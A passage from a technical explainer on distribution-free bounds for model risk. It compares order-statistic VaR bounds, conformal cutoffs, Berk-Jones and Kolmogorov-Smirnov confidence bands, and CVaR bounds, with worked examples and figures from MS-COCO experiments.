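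William Thompson took a similar approach before him. Wilks (1948), in *Order statistics*, cites Thompson's 1936 paper on confidence ranges for the median of a population of unknown form.

A manufacturer usually needs both a lower and an upper limit, since a bolt can be too thin or too thick. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) restates the result for this case. The share of the population between the r-th smallest and the m-th largest measurement follows a Beta distribution that depends only on n and the sum r + m. Covering 95% of the population therefore takes 93 measurements both for limits at the smallest and largest measurements and for a single upper limit at the second-largest. Model losses need only the upper limit because a very low loss is harmless.

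In 1942, Wilks extended the method to a second sample of fixed size, giving the probability that at least a stated fraction of that sample's observations lie within the limits. This is a batch guarantee in the sense used earlier.

*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* reports a proof by Robbins that distribution-free tolerance limits have to be order statistics, so no other function of the data can give such a limit. The paper also notes that without a known shape for the distribution, an analyst has to accept wider limits or collect a larger sample. Robbins's result does not rule out better limits that rely on an assumption about the shape.

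### How split conformal prediction differs

Split conformal prediction also sorts n calibration scores and selects one as a cutoff, but that cutoff is meant to cover one new case with probability β, averaged over calibration samples, rather than to bound VaR.

If the new loss and the n calibration losses are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, the new loss is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1 among them. It is therefore at most X(k) with probability k/(n+1), and the smallest k that makes this probability at least β is ⌈β(n+1)⌉. For n = 500 and β = 0.9, this is ⌈450.9⌉ = 451.

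The table compares the two choices for β = 0.9, with δ = 0.05 for the VaR bound. The VaR indices follow from Hulsman's tables, except the one for n = 500.

| n | Split conformal cutoff | VaR bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | X(91) | X(96) |
| 500 | X(451) | X(462) |
| 1,000 | X(901) | X(916) |
| 10,000 | X(9001) | X(9050) |

The gap, counted in places, grows roughly with the square root of n, so it shrinks as a share of the sample, from 5% at n = 100 to 0.5% at n = 10,000. But a larger sample does not make the conformal cutoff a reliable upper bound on VaR. The cutoff is too low for about 46% of calibration samples at n = 99 and 48% at n = 500, and this share approaches 50% as n grows.

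An analyst who already has a conformal cutoff can still use it to bound a population quantile, but at a lower level. Hulsman's tables show that with 1,000 cases, the cutoff X(901) is an upper bound on the 0.884-VaR with 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the cutoff X(91) bounds only the 0.848-VaR at the same confidence.

Conformal prediction also requires fewer cases at minimum. Its index ⌈β(n+1)⌉ is at most n once n reaches β/(1−β), which is 9 cases for β = 0.9, 19 for 0.95 and 99 for 0.99. A VaR bound requires at least 29, 59 and 299 cases, respectively, because it protects against an unlucky calibration sample.

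### Losses beyond the quantile

A VaR bound requires no limit on how large a loss can be. An event that affects fewer than a share 1−β of cases cannot raise the β-quantile to its own level, however severe it is. Similarly, multiplying the largest 38 of 500 losses by a million would leave the sample bound, X(462), unchanged but make the sample mean enormous.

The analyst also does not have to defend the exact size of each loss, because only the order of the losses determines which calibration case sets the VaR bound. In the earlier brain-scan example, raising the loss for a missed stroke from 100 to 1,000 would not change which case sets the bound, but it would change the reported number if that case were a missed stroke.

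However, VaR doesn't measure how bad the excluded cases are. For example, two models might predict when a parcel will arrive, with the loss equal to the error in minutes. For both models, 95% of errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes, so both have a 95% VaR of 10 minutes. The remaining errors are spread evenly between 10 and 12 minutes for the first model, but are all 1,000 minutes for the second.

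| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9-VaR | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Mean loss | 5.3 | 54.8 |
| 0.9-CVaR | 10.4 | 505 |

Every quantile up to the 0.95 level is the same for both models. With 500 calibration cases, the bound X(462) also has the same distribution for both, except when it falls among the worst 5% of cases, which happens in fewer than 1% of samples. An analyst who selects a model by its 0.9-VaR would have no reason to prefer the first. In this example, the mean is more informative than the 0.9-VaR, whereas the opposite was true for the steady and erratic classifiers.

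Raising β to 0.99 would show the difference, since the 0.99-VaR is 11.6 minutes for the first model and 1,000 minutes for the second. The 500 cases are enough to bound it, using the second-largest loss. But the 0.99-VaR still doesn't reflect how large the losses are within the worst 1% of cases, and each tenfold reduction in that fraction requires ten times the data. A limit on VaR is therefore adequate when the harm comes from crossing a threshold and hardly depends on how far the loss exceeds it, as when a part either fits or has to be scrapped. If the harm keeps growing beyond the threshold, the user has to bound a measure that includes the size of those losses.

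## Bounding the whole loss distribution at once

A single order statistic bounds one quantile, which the analyst has to choose in advance, and doesn't bound the losses beyond it. Snell and colleagues instead compute a curve from the sorted calibration losses that, with probability at least 1−δ, lies on or below the true loss CDF F at every point. An analyst can use the curve to compute an upper bound on any quantile, the mean, CVaR or any other quantile-based risk measure.

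### Why a lower bound on F is an upper bound on risk

If at least 60% of photographs have a loss of 0.2 or less, the 0.6-VaR is at most 0.2. A lower limit on the share of cases with a loss at or below some value therefore gives an upper limit on the corresponding quantile, at every level.

Let G be any CDF with G(x) ≤ F(x) for every x, and fix a level p. Every x with G(x) ≥ p also has F(x) ≥ p. The smallest x that satisfies the condition for F therefore cannot be larger than the smallest x that satisfies it for G:

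F⁻¹(p) ≤ G⁻¹(p).

The weight ψ(p) is never negative, so multiplying both sides by it and integrating keeps the inequality:

R(F) = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp ≤ ∫₀¹ ψ(p) G⁻¹(p) dp = R(G).

*Performative Risk Control* (2025), which deals with models whose predictions change the data they are later used on, gives the first step in this form. Only computing G from a sample involves probability. Whenever G lies below F everywhere, the inequalities hold simultaneously for every p and every ψ, so the analyst does not have to divide δ among the risk measures.

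The argument fails if some weights are negative. Measures of inequality often subtract some quantiles from others, so bounding them also requires an upper bound on F.

### Building the curve

As the previous section showed, F(X(i)) has the same distribution as U(i), the i-th smallest of n uniform draws, except that ties can make it larger. The analyst therefore needs heights b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ that satisfy

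P(U(i) ≥ bᵢ for every i) ≥ 1−δ.

With at least that probability, F(X(i)) ≥ bᵢ for every i, whatever the shape of F.

Many sets of heights meet this condition. Snell and colleagues derive theirs from goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a score sᵢ(u) for each place i in the sorted list. The score must never fall as u rises. Let S be the smallest of the scores s₁(U(1)), …, sₙ(U(n)), so that a low S means that at least one order statistic is unusually low.
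2. Find the critical value s_δ, the largest number for which P(S ≥ s_δ) ≥ 1−δ when the draws are uniform.
3. Invert the scores: bᵢ is the smallest u with sᵢ(u) ≥ s_δ.
4. Draw the curve G. It is 0 below X(1), equals bᵢ from X(i) up to X(i+1), stays at bₙ from X(n) up to the largest possible loss, and is 1 from there on.
5. Report R(G) for any risk measure of interest.

(The paper's formula for s_δ asks for the smallest such number instead of the largest. This must be a slip, since every sufficiently low number meets the condition.)

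The fourth step is deliberately cautious. It keeps G flat between neighbouring losses because F may rise anywhere between them. Since bₙ is below 1, the remaining 1 − bₙ of cases must be assigned the largest possible loss, so bounds on the mean and CVaR depend on knowing what that loss is.

Only the second step takes much computing. *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (Moscovich, 2020) describes a simple version of this computation. A program moves through the heights from lowest to highest and tracks, for each j, the probability that exactly j draws lie below the current height with no failure so far. Each draw above bᵢ lies below bᵢ₊₁ with probability (bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ)/(1 − bᵢ), so the number of new draws below the next height is binomial. The program discards every outcome with i or more draws below bᵢ, because U(i) is then below bᵢ, which counts as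 a failure. The total probability remaining at the end is P(S ≥ s) for the trial value s, and bisection adjusts s until this probability is 1−δ.

Moscovich sets out the calculation for upper limits on order statistics, but replacing each draw u by 1−u converts between upper and lower limits. His faster algorithm takes 0.15 seconds for a sample of 10,000. The heights depend only on n, δ and the chosen scores, so an analyst can compute them once and use them for any model and loss.

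### A worked example with ten losses

The two standard choices of score lead to differently shaped curves. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov score is sᵢ(u) = u − i/n, which gives

bᵢ = i/n − ε.

The curve therefore lies a constant distance ε below the sample's CDF, or at zero where that height would be negative. The DKW inequality from the previous section gives a simple formula for a slightly larger ε.

Each order statistic U(i) has a Beta(i, n−i+1) distribution, and the Berk-Jones score sᵢ(u) is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at most u. The height bᵢ is therefore the s_δ-quantile of the same distribution, so every order statistic has the same probability, s_δ, of falling below its height.

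For the ten photographs from the first example, with δ = 0.05, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov ε is 0.369, against 0.387 from the DKW formula. A short search gives the Berk-Jones critical value, s. With s = 0.013, at least one order statistic falls below its height in 7.7% of samples, which exceeds δ. Lowering s to 0.008 reduces this to 5%.

| Place i | Loss | Sample share i/n | Kolmogorov-Smirnov height | Berk-Jones height |
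|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.031 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.431 | 0.376 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.482 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.631 | 0.617 |

Where several photographs share a loss, the highest of their heights applies. The Berk-Jones column therefore says that at least 8.7% of all photographs have a loss of 0, at least 20.9% have a loss of 0.1 or less, at least 37.6% have 0.2 or less and at least 48.2% have 0.4 or less. The remaining 51.8% could all have a loss of 1, the maximum. The upper bound on the mean is

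0.087 × 0 + 0.122 × 0.1 + 0.167 × 0.2 + 0.106 × 0.4 + 0.518 × 1 = 0.606.

The 0.3-VaR is at most 0.2, because the height first reaches 0.3 at a loss of 0.2. The 0.9-VaR and 0.9-CVaR are bounded only by 1.0, as they must be with fewer than 29 cases.

In this example, Kolmogorov-Smirnov gives tighter bounds than Berk-Jones, 0.569 against 0.606 for the mean and 0.4 against 1.0 for the median. This is because Kolmogorov-Smirnov sets no positive height for the three smallest losses, which leaves more of the 5% for the largest ones. Its advantage at the largest losses disappears quickly as the sample grows. With 20 losses, its height at the largest loss is 0.735, while the Berk-Jones height is at least 0.741.

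### Constant width against Beta quantiles

With 500 cases, the constant width is much wider than necessary in the tail. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* by Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) gives the variance of U(i) as i(n−i+1)/((n+1)²(n+2)). The largest of 500 draws therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.002, and a margin of about 0.054 there guards against an event with a probability of less than one in a trillion.

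Berk-Jones gives the largest draw the same chance of failure as any other. Even without computing s_δ for n = 500, we can bracket it. It cannot exceed δ = 0.05, and it is at least δ/n = 0.0001, because 500 chances of 0.0001 add up to at most 0.05. These limits are enough for a comparison:

| 500 cases, δ = 0.05 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Height at the largest loss | 0.946 | between 0.982 and 0.994 |
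| Loss that bounds the 0.9-VaR | X(478) | between X(462) and X(474) |

Kolmogorov-Smirnov gives no useful bound on quantiles above the 0.946 level, whereas Berk-Jones gives useful bounds up to at least the 0.982 level. Near the median, Kolmogorov-Smirnov is tighter. It bounds the median by X(278), which has a failure probability of about 0.7% as a bound on the median alone. Berk-Jones allows a smaller failure probability than that at each position in the sorted losses, so it has to bound the median by a loss further up the list.

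Dividing each deviation by its standard deviation would be simpler but works badly, for reasons Moscovich and colleagues explain. The smallest order statistics have very skewed distributions, so deviations of many standard deviations are not rare there. In a sample of 100, one version of this test needs a threshold above 10 standard deviations to keep its false alarm rate at 1%, so it would miss a deviation of 5.8 standard deviations at the median. Comparing Beta probabilities avoids the problem because a probability of 0.001 means the same thing for a skewed distribution as for a symmetric one.

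Berk and Jones proposed this statistic in 1979, along with an approximation that needed no Beta probabilities, which were hard to compute at the time. Moscovich and colleagues note that the approximation became known as the Berk-Jones statistic while the exact version received far less attention. Owen built confidence bands from the approximation in 1995, and Snell and colleagues use the exact version.

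Later bands mostly improve the middle of the distribution. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) describes one that is asymptotically at least as good as Owen's everywhere and far more accurate in the centre. There is little room for improvement at the very top, because the same paper gives a limit for any valid band, which implies that at δ = 0.05 the height at the largest loss can exceed 1 − 1/n in at most about 14% of samples.

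### Dropping the quantiles that do not matter

An analyst who wants a bound on the 0.9-CVaR does not need the heights at the smallest losses. The full Berk-Jones curve still allows for failure at each of those places, which lowers the heights in the tail. Snell and colleagues therefore introduce a truncated version, in which S is the smallest score over places k to n only. Covering fewer places raises the critical value and the remaining heights.

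Snell and colleagues choose the smallest k whose height, after truncation at k, reaches β_min, the lowest quantile level of interest. Any smaller k would lower the heights by including a place that does not affect the bound at β_min or above.

With β_min = 0.5, only the two largest of the ten photographs' losses remain, and the critical value rises from 0.008 to 0.031. The height at the ninth loss rises from 0.482 to 0.571, and the height at the tenth from 0.617 to 0.707. Because 0.571 is above 0.5, the bound on the median falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The bound on the average loss over the worst half of photographs falls from 1.0 to 0.92. An analyst who needed only the ninth loss could raise its height further, to 0.606.

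The truncated curve is still valid below β_min, but it is loose there because every lower quantile gets the same bound, X(k). For the VaR-interval, Snell and colleagues also drop places at the top of the list once the heights reach β_max. Above β_max, this two-sided version gives only the largest possible loss as the bound.

### The MS-COCO comparison

Snell and colleagues compared these methods in the MS-COCO setup described earlier (1,000 trials, 500 calibration cases, 500 thresholds and δ = 0.05). For each method, they selected the threshold with the lowest guarantee and then measured the loss, which lies between 0 and 1, on 1,500 other photographs. The table gives the average guarantees, with a dash where they report none. The VaR-interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95, and VaR and CVaR use β = 0.9.

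| Method | Mean | VaR | VaR-interval | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-Bentkus bound on the mean | 0.097 | 0.968 | – | – |
| Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound on the mean | 0.055 | – | – | – |
| DKW at separate quantile levels | – | 0.287 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.142 | 0.287 | 0.581 | 0.971 |
| Order statistics at separate levels | – | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.454 |
| Berk-Jones | 0.088 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.453 |
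| Berk-Jones, truncated below | – | – | 0.183 | 0.419 |
| Berk-Jones, truncated on both sides | – | – | 0.182 | – |
| Lowest loss on test data | 0.048 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.207 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov guarantee for CVaR, 0.971, is almost worthless because the band has constant width. Dividing δ among 500 thresholds raises the margin to about 0.096. The curve then stops at a height of about 0.904, so the bound must assign the maximum loss of 1 to about 96% of the worst tenth of cases, which alone contributes about 0.96. The Berk-Jones curve goes much higher, so it assigns the maximum to a much smaller part of the tail.

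The DKW figure for CVaR is even worse, but it understates how tight the inequality can be. Snell and colleagues applied it separately at 50 quantile levels and divided the failure probability among them, although one application already covers every level. The division raises the margin above 0.1, so no quantile in the worst tenth gets a bound below 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov row gives the result of the same idea without this unnecessary division.

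A grid of 50 separate order-statistic bounds is about as good as the full Berk-Jones curve here, as long as the analyst knows the range of levels in advance. For CVaR, the grid guarantees 0.454 and the full curve 0.453. For the VaR-interval, both guarantee 0.189. The gain over the grid comes from truncation, which lowers the CVaR guarantee by about 8% and the VaR-interval guarantee by about 4%.

Even the best CVaR guarantee is well above the loss on test data, partly because it covers 500 thresholds at once. Snell and colleagues found that the bounds failed far less often than the allowed rate δ.

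As with the single-quantile bounds, large differences between guarantees mostly had little effect on the model's actual losses. The exception was the DKW bound on CVaR, which was 1.0 at every threshold and so gave no basis for choosing between them. The selected threshold had a CVaR of 0.500 on test data. With this loss function, a model scores 0.5 if it lists every category or none. A loose bound may still lead to a good threshold, but only if it is informative for at least some thresholds.

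In a follow-up paper, *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023) also say the Berk-Jones bound is typically much tighter than the DKW bound.

### Choosing the risk measure afterwards

The main advantage of a whole curve is that the user can choose the risk measure after seeing the data. Suppose a hospital selects a threshold by its 0.9-VaR, and an auditor later asks for the 0.95-VaR and the mean. A bound based on one order statistic covers neither. With the Berk-Jones curve, the hospital can calculate both from the heights it already has, and the original δ covers all three figures together. The guarantee would hold even if the auditor looked at the results and picked the measure on which the model did worst.

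Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, give a practical reason for wanting this freedom. A company that puts a language model on a phone might choose between a slower, better version and a faster, weaker one. The delay users tolerate may change as new uses appear, so a guarantee for one fixed target could soon be out of date. Curves for both versions let the company compare them at any level of reliability.

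They tested the idea on 43 settings for generating database queries with a language model. They used 50 calibration cases to select the 30 settings with the lowest average loss, then computed a curve for each from the same cases. This gave lower guaranteed losses than splitting the cases between selecting settings and computing curves. However, the guarantee is weaker than that of Snell and colleagues, because it limits the expected share of selected settings whose curves fail rather than the chance that any curve fails.

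This freedom makes each individual bound looser. In the MS-COCO tests, the full Berk-Jones curve gave an upper bound of 0.179 on VaR, about 8% above the 0.166 from a single order statistic. The difference was larger for the mean, where the curve gave 0.088 and the best specialised bound gave 0.055. One reason is that high and low sampling errors partly cancel in the mean, so a bound on the mean alone can be tighter. The curve has to allow for unfavourable errors at every quantile at once.

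A user who wants to choose any quantile level afterwards must accept the looser bounds that come with a full curve. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that a confidence band for a CDF is equivalent to a guarantee that holds at all levels at once. Upper bounds on every quantile already define a lower bound on F, so only its shape is left to choose. For the ten photographs, the full Berk-Jones curve allows each place a failure probability of 0.008, about what each of six separate quantile bounds would get if they shared δ equally. A user with one or two measures in mind should bound them directly, while one who expects many requests should compute the curve.

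A truncated curve is useful to the auditor only for the range of levels the analyst had in mind. The heights still apply to a new loss function if it is an increasing function of the old one, such as its square, because the cases stay in the same order. If the order changes, the analyst needs a second curve and must divide δ between the two.

More data also does not always bring a quantile bound down to the true value. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), which uses a single DKW band to bound means, quantiles and CVaR, gives an example in which the loss is 1 half the time and 2 the other half. The true median is 1, because exactly half the cases have a loss of 1 or less. But any margin for sampling error puts the lower bound on that share below one half, so the bound on the median is 2 however large the sample. A bound based on a single order statistic has the same problem. Bounds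 on the mean and CVaR do not, because the margin shrinks as the sample grows and moves a smaller share of cases from 1 to 2.

Recent tests suggest that bounding the whole loss distribution can be very conservative when the aim is to meet a fixed risk target. Shi and colleagues used 200 calibration cases to choose thresholds for MS-COCO, with the share of missed objects as the loss. Under the truncated Berk-Jones bound, the CVaR on test data stayed below the target in all 1,000 trials, but it averaged 0.325 below it. Their own method, which controls the risk of a finite test batch, reduced that gap to 0.082. It also listed an average of 3.3 categories per photograph, compared with 6.8 under the Berk-Jones bound.

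## Conditional value-at-risk and the need for a largest possible loss

CVaR bounds are usually looser than VaR bounds from the same calibration sample, and they depend on a known largest loss. An analyst therefore needs a reason to bound CVaR at all. The usual argument for it has four premises:

1. A measure of the worst cases should rise when those cases get worse.
2. CVaR does so, but VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond its quantile.
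3. Spreading the same amount over several independent risks of the same kind should not raise a measure of risk.
4. CVaR never rises in that situation, but VaR sometimes does.

The two earlier parcel-delivery models support the claim about size, because they had the same 0.9-VaR despite very different worst errors. The claim about spreading risks is less obvious. Suppose a bank can lend £100 to one borrower or £50 to each of two. Each borrower independently has a 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing.

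| | One loan of £100 | Two loans of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing anything | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing the full £100 | 4% | 0.16% |
| 0.95-VaR | £0 | £50 |
| 0.95-CVaR | £80 | £51.60 |

The single loan has a VaR of zero because its default probability is just below 5%. Splitting the money between two loans makes a total loss 25 times less likely, but it raises the chance of some loss above 5%, so VaR rises to £50. CVaR falls by about a third. Whether VaR ranks the pair as riskier depends on the quantile level. The 0.99-VaR is £100 for the single loan and £50 for the pair, which correctly ranks the pair as less risky.

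Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, prefer CVaR because it is "coherent" and VaR is not. Coherence is a set of conditions that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999, one of which is that the risk of a sum of losses never exceeds the sum of their risks. This condition matters a great deal to a bank, which adds up its losses, but less for a model whose users each experience the loss on their own case, because nobody adds those losses together. For most model evaluations, the argument for CVaR is therefore that it accounts for the size of the losses that VaR excludes.

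### What VaR has in its favour

Defenders of VaR can reply that it is easier to estimate. Kagrecha and colleagues note that strong results for VaR need no assumption about the tail, while results for CVaR are harder to obtain.

VaR is also easier than CVaR to check against new data, a process called backtesting in finance. If a claimed 0.9-VaR is correct, each new loss has at most a 10% chance of exceeding it, so an auditor only has to count the losses that do. In 500 new cases, the chance of 62 or more such losses would be less than 5%. To check CVaR, the auditor also has to average the sizes of the largest losses, and a single case can dominate that average.

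That sensitivity gives VaR another advantage when the data contain mistakes. The 0.9-CVaR of 500 losses is the average of the largest 50. If a clerk records one loss as 100 instead of 0.1, the sample CVaR rises by about 2, while the sample VaR doesn't move. But this robustness is harmful if the loss of 100 really happened, so an analyst should correct recording errors before computing either measure, rather than choose VaR to avoid their effects.

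These replies show that VaR is easier to measure, and leave open whether it measures the right thing.

Bank regulators chose CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. In January 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, announced a shift from VaR to expected shortfall in its capital rules for market risk, to ensure "prudent capture" of tail risk. In a later note, the Committee explained that expected shortfall makes up for VaR's shortcomings on extreme losses. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced the 2016 standard in 2019, kept expected shortfall. According to AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a study guide for finance exams, the change was from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall.

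The lower level of 97.5% keeps expected shortfall close to 99% VaR when losses don't have heavy tails. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR. The change from VaR to expected shortfall therefore mainly affects banks whose losses have unusually heavy tails.

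Basel's choice of expected shortfall is limited evidence for distribution-free work. According to BIS's *Internal models approach*, banks have flexibility in how they model expected shortfall, subject to minimum standards, so a bank can fill in the tail with modelling assumptions that a distribution-free bound does not allow.

### Why unbounded losses rule out a useful bound

If losses have no known maximum, no useful distribution-free upper bound exists for CVaR or for the mean, because a loss can be too rare to appear in the sample but large enough to determine the average.

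To prove this, let U be any upper bound computed from n losses, and suppose it is valid with probability at least 1−δ for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Let F be any such distribution and c any number, however large. Let G be the distribution whose losses are drawn from F with probability 1−ε and equal M = c/ε with probability ε.

The mean of G is at least εM = c, and its CVaR is at least as high as its mean. So whenever U is below c on a sample from G, the bound is false. With probability (1−ε)ⁿ, the sample contains only ordinary draws and is indistinguishable from a sample from F. Therefore

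(1−ε)ⁿ · P_F(U < c) ≤ P_G(U < c) ≤ δ.

Letting ε shrink to zero gives P_F(U < c) ≤ δ. Since c can be any number, U is finite with probability at most δ. A valid bound must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time when δ = 0.05, even if the model's actual losses never exceed 1.

For example, let n = 500, ε = 0.0001 and M = 1,000,000. The sample misses the large loss 95.1% of the time, although that loss contributes 100 to the mean and 1,000 to the 0.9-CVaR.

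VaR does not have this problem because rare losses cannot raise it to their own size. Unseen losses of size M could raise the 0.9-VaR to M only if they made up more than 10% of cases, and 500 draws would almost certainly have included some of them.

Lower bounds on CVaR also don't require a largest possible loss, because an unobserved large loss can only make the true CVaR higher. They require a smallest possible loss instead, which is usually zero. An auditor can therefore show that a claimed CVaR is too low without knowing the largest possible loss, but needs to know it to show that the claim is high enough.

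If the analyst knows a largest possible loss B, M cannot exceed B, so a finite bound is possible. The same reasoning also sets a minimum for that bound. Suppose all 500 calibration losses are 0. A model with a loss of B on 0.597% of cases would still produce 500 zeros slightly more than 5% of the time, and its 0.9-CVaR is 0.0597B. So even when every calibration loss is 0, no valid method can give an upper bound on the 0.9-CVaR below about 0.06B. Snell and colleagues' theorem allows the largest loss to be infinite, but their bounds on CVaR and the mean are then infinite too.

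### Turning a bound on the mean into a bound on CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR through an ordinary mean:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(X − t)₊]/(1−β) },

where (X − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Raising t by a small step adds that step to the first term and lowers the second by the step times P(X > t)/(1−β). This is worthwhile as long as more than a share 1−β of cases exceed t, so the minimum lies at the β-VaR. There the expression equals VaR plus the average excess over it among the worst 1−β of cases, which is CVaR. For the ten photographs at β = 0.9, setting t = 0.2 gives 1.2, and setting t = 0.4 gives the correct value of 1.0.

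Because CVaR is the minimum, every other t gives a value that is at least as high. So if U is an upper confidence bound on the mean excess over a fixed t, then with probability at least 1−δ,

CVaR ≤ t + U/(1−β).

The excess is a loss between 0 and B − t, so any valid mean bound works, including Hoeffding-Bentkus, Waudby-Smith-Ramdas and Gaffke's. At t = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier conversion that divides a bound on the mean by 1−β. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) likewise bounds CVaR by reducing the problem to estimating expectations.

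The analyst has to choose t before seeing the calibration losses. If the analyst tries many values and reports the lowest bound, the overall chance of failure can exceed δ, because the bound at each value can fail. The analyst can safely choose t using other data, or try k values and allow each a failure probability of δ/k.

Suppose 500 calibration losses consist of 450 zeros, 25 losses of 0.2 and 25 of 0.6, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The sample 0.9-CVaR is 0.4. At t = 0.2, the mean excess is 0.02, and the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.037 on the expected excess. The CVaR bound is then 0.2 + 0.037/0.1, or about 0.57. The less suitable choices t = 0 and t = 0.6 give 0.65 and 0.62, so a poor choice of t loosens the bound but leaves it usable.

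### The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, start from the whole loss distribution instead, which avoids choosing t. They lower the sample CDF by the DKW margin ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and compute the CVaR of the resulting curve. With X(n+1) = B, the bound is

B − (1/(1−β)) · Σᵢ (X(i+1) − X(i)) · (i/n − ε − β)₊,

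where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. It holds for δ up to 0.5.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite this in a form that is much easier to interpret. Let w = ε/(1−β). If w is below 1, the bound equals

w · B + (1−w) · (average of the worst share 1−β−ε of the sample).

If w is 1 or more, the bound is B. For 500 cases and β = 0.9, w is 0.547, so more than half of the bound's weight is on B, a loss that may never have occurred. For the sample above, with B = 1, the bound is 0.547 × 1 + 0.453 × 0.6, or 0.82.

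The earlier standard was Brown's 2007 bound, which requires a continuous loss distribution. For losses between 0 and B, it adds B√(5 ln(3/δ)/((1−β)n)) to the sample CVaR. With 500 cases and β = 0.9, this margin is 0.64B. Thomas and Learned-Miller report that their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's. Their upper bound can be looser, but in their experiments it was significantly tighter in most cases.

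The exceptions matter for rare failures. Brown's margin grows with 1/√(1−β), while w grows with 1/(1−β). At β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound stays at B until the sample reaches 14,979 cases. Brown's bound can fall below B once the sample reaches about 2,050 cases, if the sample CVaR is close to zero. Pariente and Indelman and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) both describe the newer bounds as tighter than Brown's without mentioning these exceptions.

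The published paper also said, mistakenly, that the upper bound does not depend on the largest possible loss, B, and so does well when that loss is large but rare. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The upper bound does not depend on the smallest possible loss, but it rises in direct proportion to B, so setting B too high loosens the bound.

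### Optimisation-based bounds

Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, treat the bound as an optimisation problem: find the highest value the risk measure takes among all distributions within a certain distance of the sample. If the distance is the largest vertical gap between two CDFs, the worst distribution is the sample with the lowest share c of its losses moved to B, the largest possible loss. This distribution is the worst for any risk measure that never falls when losses rise.

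For CVaR, this is the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound with a slightly larger margin, because Liang and Luo use the two-sided DKW inequality. On the 500-loss sample with B = 1, it gives 0.84 instead of 0.82.

Liang and Luo compare their bounds with an older approach that adds a fixed margin based on how fast the risk measure can change (its Lipschitz constant). For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 100,000 cases and the worst 5% as the tail, their formulas give a margin of 0.086 for the older approach and at most 0.0043 for the new one. The new bounds also do better in their experiments on five Beta distributions. But the experiments do not include the bounds of Brown or of Thomas and Learned-Miller, so the comparison only shows an improvement over the fixed margin.

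They also try the Wasserstein distance, the area between two CDFs. The general guarantee they cite for it has such large constants that, with fewer than about 7.8 million cases, the CVaR bound for the worst 10% at δ = 0.05 is no better than B. In the experiments, they use a much smaller radius, B times the DKW margin. That radius is valid, but it allows every distribution that the vertical-gap version allows, plus others, so its upper bound can never be lower than that version's.

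Pariente and Indelman extend the idea to cases where sampling the real losses takes a lot of computation. The analyst samples from a substitute distribution that takes less, and adds the largest gap between the two CDFs to the DKW margin. In a simulation that replaced a mixture of normal curves with a single normal curve, this made the computation about three times faster. The guarantee depends on knowing the gap, but Pariente and Indelman estimated it by sampling both distributions.

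### How the bound changes with B

The table uses the same 500 losses throughout, with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Only the assumed largest loss changes.

| | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, single order statistic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean, simple Hoeffding | 0.095 | 0.59 | 5.5 |
| CVaR, Thomas and Learned-Miller | 0.82 | 5.7 | 55 |
| CVaR, mean excess over t = 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 7.1 |

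At B = 100, the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound is 55, although no observed loss exceeds 0.6. The Rockafellar-Uryasev method gives a much lower bound because the sharper Hoeffding bound is tighter when the mean excess is tiny compared with B, as it is here. The choice of t hardly matters in this case, as t = 0 would give 7.5. The bound also could not be much lower, since even 500 losses of zero would require a bound of at least 6.0.

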